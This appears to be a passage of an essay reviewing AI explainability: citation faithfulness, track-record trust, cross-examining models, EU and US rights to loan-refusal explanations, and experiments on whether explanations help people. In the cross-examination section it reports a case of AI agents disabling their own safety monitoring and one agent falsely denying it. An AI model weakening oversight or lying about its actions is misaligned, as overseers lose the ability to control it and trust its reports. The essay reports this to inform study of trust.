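Correctness matters more to the applicant than faithfulness. If a report on defaults supports what the lender says about borrowers like her, she has a reason to believe it, whether or not the model used the report. Faithfulness becomes important when a source turns out to be wrong, because correcting the source will correct the next answer only if the model relies on it. A model that answers from memory will keep making the same claim.

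### How often sources support the claim

Early chatbots were known for inventing references. Most citations now lead to a real document, but the document often doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For 12 of them, more than 94 percent of the links worked, and for all the leading models, more than 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant. But those pages may not have supported nearly half of the specific claims attributed to them.

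*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations in answers to biomedical research questions by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Of 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4 percent supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it, and 15.9 percent didn't support it at all. A different AI judge put the unsupportive share at 10.6 percent. Citations that support only part of a claim may be the most troublesome in practice, because a reader who checks quickly will find something in the paper that matches.

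*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems research questions along with related papers and asked whether anyone had already studied each question. When a system claimed that one of the papers was a near match, independent checks rejected the claim in 26 of 38 cases. With so few cases, the true rate is very uncertain. When the systems checked their own work, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong claims but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones.

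Developers would like a second model to check citations automatically. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models as checkers on deliberately hard cases. It scored them with F1, which reaches a maximum of 1 and is high only if a checker finds most of the supported claims and rarely passes an unsupported one. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on judging whether a page supported the claim, too close together to show that any one was better than another.

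Readers could check instead, but few seem to. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. If the lender's letter cites a report on defaults, the applicant should open it to see whom it covers. If it is a study of business loans, it is real and its subject is relevant, but she could learn almost nothing from it about a household with high debt.

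### A record of being right

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations from AI. He pointed out that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Theories about how the body works are often incomplete or wrong, and plausible ones have led doctors to harm patients. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were known to precede sudden death. Doctors learned that the treatment was killing people only when a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

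London concludes that doctors can be justified in using a diagnostic system without knowing how it reaches its answers if careful tests show that it is accurate for the task and the kind of patients they will use it for. Nobody should assume that it works for other tasks or patients.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) similarly argues that people do not need full transparency to trust science that uses AI. Peters adds that developers can check whether tools such as LIME and SHAP have found the inputs that matter. For example, they can train several models on the same data and see whether LIME explains them in the same way. That check is weaker than it sounds, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, in which case correct explanations of them would differ.

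The main objection to relying on a track record is that conditions change. The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death would have had an excellent record on past patients. But a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have withheld the intensive care that had made its predictions accurate.

The comparison with aspirin also weakens here. Aspirin works the same way in every hospital, even if no one knows how, but a model may depend on something local, such as one hospital's habits or the make of its scanner. London's condition partly answers this objection, since a system would need new tests whenever its setting changed. But someone has to notice the change, and it is hard to know which changes affect a model whose workings are unknown.

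Average accuracy can also hide a group for which the model fails. A model that is right 95 percent of the time could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5 percent of patients. Testers can measure accuracy separately only for the groups they think of.

A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its figures can therefore support its approvals much better than its refusals. The lender could fill this gap by approving a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse and checking whether they repay, though that would cost money. Until it does, a claim that the model is 95 percent accurate is mostly about people who were approved, so it does little to justify a refusal.

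### Cross-examination

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioral scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, propose "interactive explainability", which means asking an AI system for its reasons and testing its replies, as people do with one another. They point out that people are black boxes too, since nobody can inspect another person's 100 billion neurons, yet people manage to predict, trust and correct one another this way.

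Psychologists have known for decades that people can confabulate, sincerely giving reasons for their choices that aren't the real ones. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the researchers suggested that it might have played a part, virtually all denied it.

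If human testimony is so unreliable, Chater and Myers argue, people must get along by checking it. They recommend several kinds of check, which a loan officer could use on a language model that had refused the applicant:

- Change an assumption. "Would you still refuse her if she had a guarantor?"
- Ask for a justification. "Why should a guarantor make a difference?"
- Compare related cases. "You approved her neighbor, who has the same income and the same debt. What is different?"
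- Bring up an earlier statement. "You told another applicant that high debt was never enough for a refusal. Why is it enough now?"

The method needs no prepared questions, since each question can follow from the last reply. Researchers have used formal dialogues to try to make the method more systematic. In *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021), an "investigator" program questions a "suspect" program about a learning system's behavior, then checks the replies against a policy the system is supposed to follow. For example, a lender's policy might be that an applicant's address must never affect the decision.

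A contradiction is useful evidence because at least one of the two statements must be wrong. GPT-5.2 gave a principle of not intervening as the reason for its choice in the car dilemma, and one further question was enough to discredit that reason. A questioner can also put the same question to separate copies of a model, which a lawyer cannot do with a human witness. If the copies can't see each other's replies, none of them can adjust its answer to match the others.

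Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because all the copies went through the same training and may have learned the same false explanation. A hundred copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably all have given the same false explanation, that they added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the error. The self-explanation tests that compare a model's explanation with its behavior would miss it too. They catch a false explanation only if it leads to a wrong prediction, and carrying the 1 predicts the correct sum, which is what the model produces.

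Chater and Myers concede that the comparison with people has limits. People share a body plan and an evolutionary history, which gives them some basis for guessing each other's reasons. They also warn that a system can be coherent in conversation because it is trying to deceive. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes a case of a false answer. Agents in two cases had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behavior might have been benign persistence at a task, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

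Someone who had only the agent's word would have had little reason to doubt it. Courts face the same problem with human witnesses. Besides cross-examining them, courts compare their testimony with documents and other witnesses' accounts, and punish perjury. For an AI agent, the obvious document to check is a record of the commands it ran. Chater and Myers likewise think internal analysis still matters a great deal for safety, and they present questioning as a basis for everyday trust.

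### Reasons that a lender must give

An applicant who is refused a loan usually can't test the lender's model herself, because the lender controls access to it. The law determines what she can demand. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is a decision that is necessary for a contract, but in that case she can still have a person intervene, state her own view and contest the result.

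Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Only a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too poor. The court held that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data about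 them would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. If the company says the information would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

Under this judgment, the lender couldn't satisfy the applicant by sending her the network's weights. It would be much more likely to succeed by telling her, "We used your income, your debt and whether you had a guarantor, and we would have approved you with a guarantor." The lender can keep the model closed, but its explanation must be true, since the court asked for the principles actually applied. Having an employee sign the refusal doesn't always remove this duty. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on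 it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to certain uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for Article 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest, so an applicant may have to wait until then to rely on Article 86.

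In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle refused applicants to a statement of the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official interpretation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be ones that actually counted in the decision, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why each one counted.

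Under the interpretation, a lender that uses a scoring system may pick the principal reasons in more than one way. It may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different lists for the same person, much as SHAP scores change with the background data. An American notice could accurately list "level of debt; no guarantor" without telling the applicant that fixing either problem would be enough. She could learn that from a counterfactual explanation of the kind the European court described.

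None of these rules makes the lender answer her last question, why it is right to require a guarantor, but discrimination law sometimes does. If the requirement put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, EU law would oblige the lender to show that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The lender would then need evidence about defaults and less harmful alternatives, and it couldn't get either by examining the model.

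## What explanations do for the people who receive them

Under the European court's ruling, a lender has to give a refused applicant an explanation she can understand. The explanation may not help her, or a loan officer who reads it, make better decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers show them to some participants but not to others and compare how well the two groups perform.

### Three things to measure

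The most direct test of whether people understand a model is simulation, in which they predict its output. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. People predicted more accurately after reading GPT-4's explanation. Language models given the same kind of task also improved with explanations. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points on average, while a stronger one gained only about 15 because it already predicted fairly well without them.

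A second measure is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer makes a decision, sees the model's recommendation and then decides again. Researchers calculate two rates:

- Adoption of right advice: when the officer was wrong at first and the model was right, how often does the officer switch?
- Resistance to wrong advice: when the officer was right at first and the model was wrong, how often does the officer stand firm?

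Someone who always follows the model accepts 100 percent of its correct advice and rejects none of its wrong advice, so an explanation helps only if it raises one of these rates without lowering the other too much. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). If two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, an officer who follows the same advice on both gets one right and one wrong, even though the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer followed whichever was more likely to be right, the model or the officer's own judgment.

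The third measure is whether a person and a model together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations without meeting this standard. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with a program's help. The program alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so adding people lowered accuracy.

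### Early disappointments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether readable models help people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same predictions, so differences between the groups could only come from how the model was presented.

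People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's price estimates. But they didn't follow those estimates more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The model also priced two apartments in the test far too high, both with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

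The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the odd layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Anyone looking at the two-fact formula could have worked out that the model ignored bedrooms, but only if they thought to ask whether it used them.

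Experts can make similar mistakes. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two interpretability tools, one for additive models and one for SHAP. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, even when the researchers had manipulated the output, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people a better chance of improving on the AI. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an LSAT answer.

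In one study, people working with an AI did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly canceled out. The researchers also tried giving reasons for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve the results either.

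### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

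The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. The October results, published in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), cover 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from far fewer comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

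The 2026 analysis also found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The explanations may have improved people's judgment, or they may have merely persuaded people to follow the AI, which would also raise their scores if the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

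### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Fok and Weld proposed that the results are mixed because an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or search the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less work than finding a route.

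Checking can make a team better than both its members. If a person can recognize every right answer the AI gives, and solves the remaining cases alone, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and a person who solves 60 percent of the remaining cases, the team reaches 88 percent. If the person can't tell which answers are right and always follows the AI, the team stays at 70 percent.

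The same kind of explanation, such as highlighted text, may let readers check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

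Fok and Weld listed 29 experiments. In five, they judged that the explanations let people check the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation was also enough. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were classifying published studies, so they could have known the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

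In their view, faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If an AI guessed that a maze had an exit and then drew a route to it, the route would still prove that the exit existed. A faithful account of how a lender's model predicted default can't show a loan officer whether the applicant will default, because that hasn't happened yet. It could still help the applicant check the inputs. If the lender says it refused her because of a debt she has already repaid, she can show that its records are wrong.

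### Results that fit, and some that don't

The apartment experiments mostly fit this account, since a pricing formula doesn't reveal what an apartment sold for. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and colleagues that appear to be an exception. Participants classified data tables or short texts with an AI's help. Highlighting the important inputs didn't improve their overall performance, but showing them similar examples did. Similar examples provide evidence about whether an answer is right, but they can't prove it. Counting any such evidence as verification would make these studies fit the account, but it would also make the account much harder to refute.

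The LSAT results are also hard to classify. Fok and Weld judged that the written arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment didn't let people check the AI's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, people answered 48.5 percent of LSAT questions correctly when they saw only the AI's predictions, 55.5 percent when human experts explained the predictions, and 72.5 percent when a language model did. People were also most likely to recover from wrong predictions when they had the language model's explanations, but they still did so less than half the time. Readers can compare an argument about a logic question with the question itself, so a clearer argument may be easier to check.

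Fluent explanations can also mislead people about how accurate a language model is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people generally overestimated models' accuracy after reading their standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately made the answers hard to check. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The participants were in five groups that differed in what they saw with each answer.

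| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

One-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The researchers conclude that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against, although in the researchers' table the summaries also improved both rates slightly. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2 and 46.9 percent is about seven judgments and could easily be chance.

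Participants also rated how well the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the model's actual reasoning. A different model had written the arguments after the AI had answered, so people preferred the more plausible account to the one more likely to be faithful.

### Doctors with language models

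Professionals might check explanations better because they know the subject. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

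The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to doctors using the reasoning to judge the advice. But GPT-4's advice was also better in that group, with 80 percent of its diagnoses correct compared with 75 percent in the single-diagnosis group. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format.

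The figures on wrong advice also give little evidence that radiologists checked it. The radiologists accepted about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent when they saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant called CORA that cites medical sources. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The study's figures for a subset of the questions imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time.

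When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9 percent of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34.0 percent if none did. When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

This is a problem for any simple version of the verification account. Checking the sources usually helped the doctors, but sometimes it led them to the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Nobody in the study received CORA's answers without sources, so we can't tell how much the sources contributed to the overall gain.

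Other research has had better results with sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Whether sources help probably depends on how often readers can tell that a source doesn't support the answer.

Explanations also don't reliably undo the effects of bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers from a language model hindered physicians, and that showing them the model's chain of thought afterwards didn't help.

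### Does it help to ask follow-up questions?

People found answers faster and more accurately with TalkToModel than with a dashboard, but that study didn't test whether they could tell when the model was wrong. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. The participants made an initial decision, saw the advice of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and decided again.

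One group saw only the advice. A second group could also use a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation. Two more groups got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed options, and one version of this chatbot also prompted users to compare the explanations with their own reasons. The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which selected from the explanation tools and put the results into words.

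| Explanation | Adopted right advice (%) | Resisted wrong advice (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 57 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 50 | 29 | 65 |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 60 | 23 | 67 |
| The same, with the user's own reasons | 52 | 26 | 64 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48 | 11 | 63 |

Every kind of explanation made people worse at resisting wrong advice, especially the GPT-4 chatbot, which let them ask questions freely. The differences in final accuracy weren't statistically significant. People who used the chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those without explanations. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the inputs that mattered most to the model, though their answers were judged against SHAP scores, which are an imperfect standard.

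Conversation had better effects in an experiment reported in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023). The 120 participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, which gave the same answers but had different explanations, made with LIME or GradCAM. Half then discussed the explanations with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The other half studied the explanations alone for 15 minutes.

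After participants talked with an expert, the share of correct choices rose from 38 to 53 percent for LIME and from 82 to 92 percent for GradCAM, while studying alone made little difference. The participants asked 397 questions, many about basics such as what a deep learning model is. The expert could answer these questions, which was an advantage over software that only displays scores.

The conversations also raised people's trust in the explanations. This added trust was reasonable here, because the researchers had picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. The study therefore shows that follow-up questions can help people understand a useful explanation, but not whether they help people reject a misleading one.

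In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could correct a bad model. They trained a readable additive model on too little data, so that it made odd predictions, such as more bicycle rentals in high winds. Forty-two people studied its curves with help from either a language model or a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants then predicted rentals for new cases without that help. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the additive model. Those who had used the language model did about as well as those who had used the list.

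The curves could reveal a pattern that made no sense, though they didn't let anyone verify a prediction. Fok and Weld accept spotting such patterns as another way for explanations to help. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations, because people also saw the true rentals during practice and nobody worked without the curves. It was a pilot, and participants made only modest use of either kind of help.

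So far there is better evidence that follow-up questions help people understand a model than that they help people decide when to trust it. For the refused applicant, understanding may be enough. If she asks whether a guarantor would have changed the decision, the lender can rerun the model with one and tell her. But a loan officer can't tell from that answer whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.
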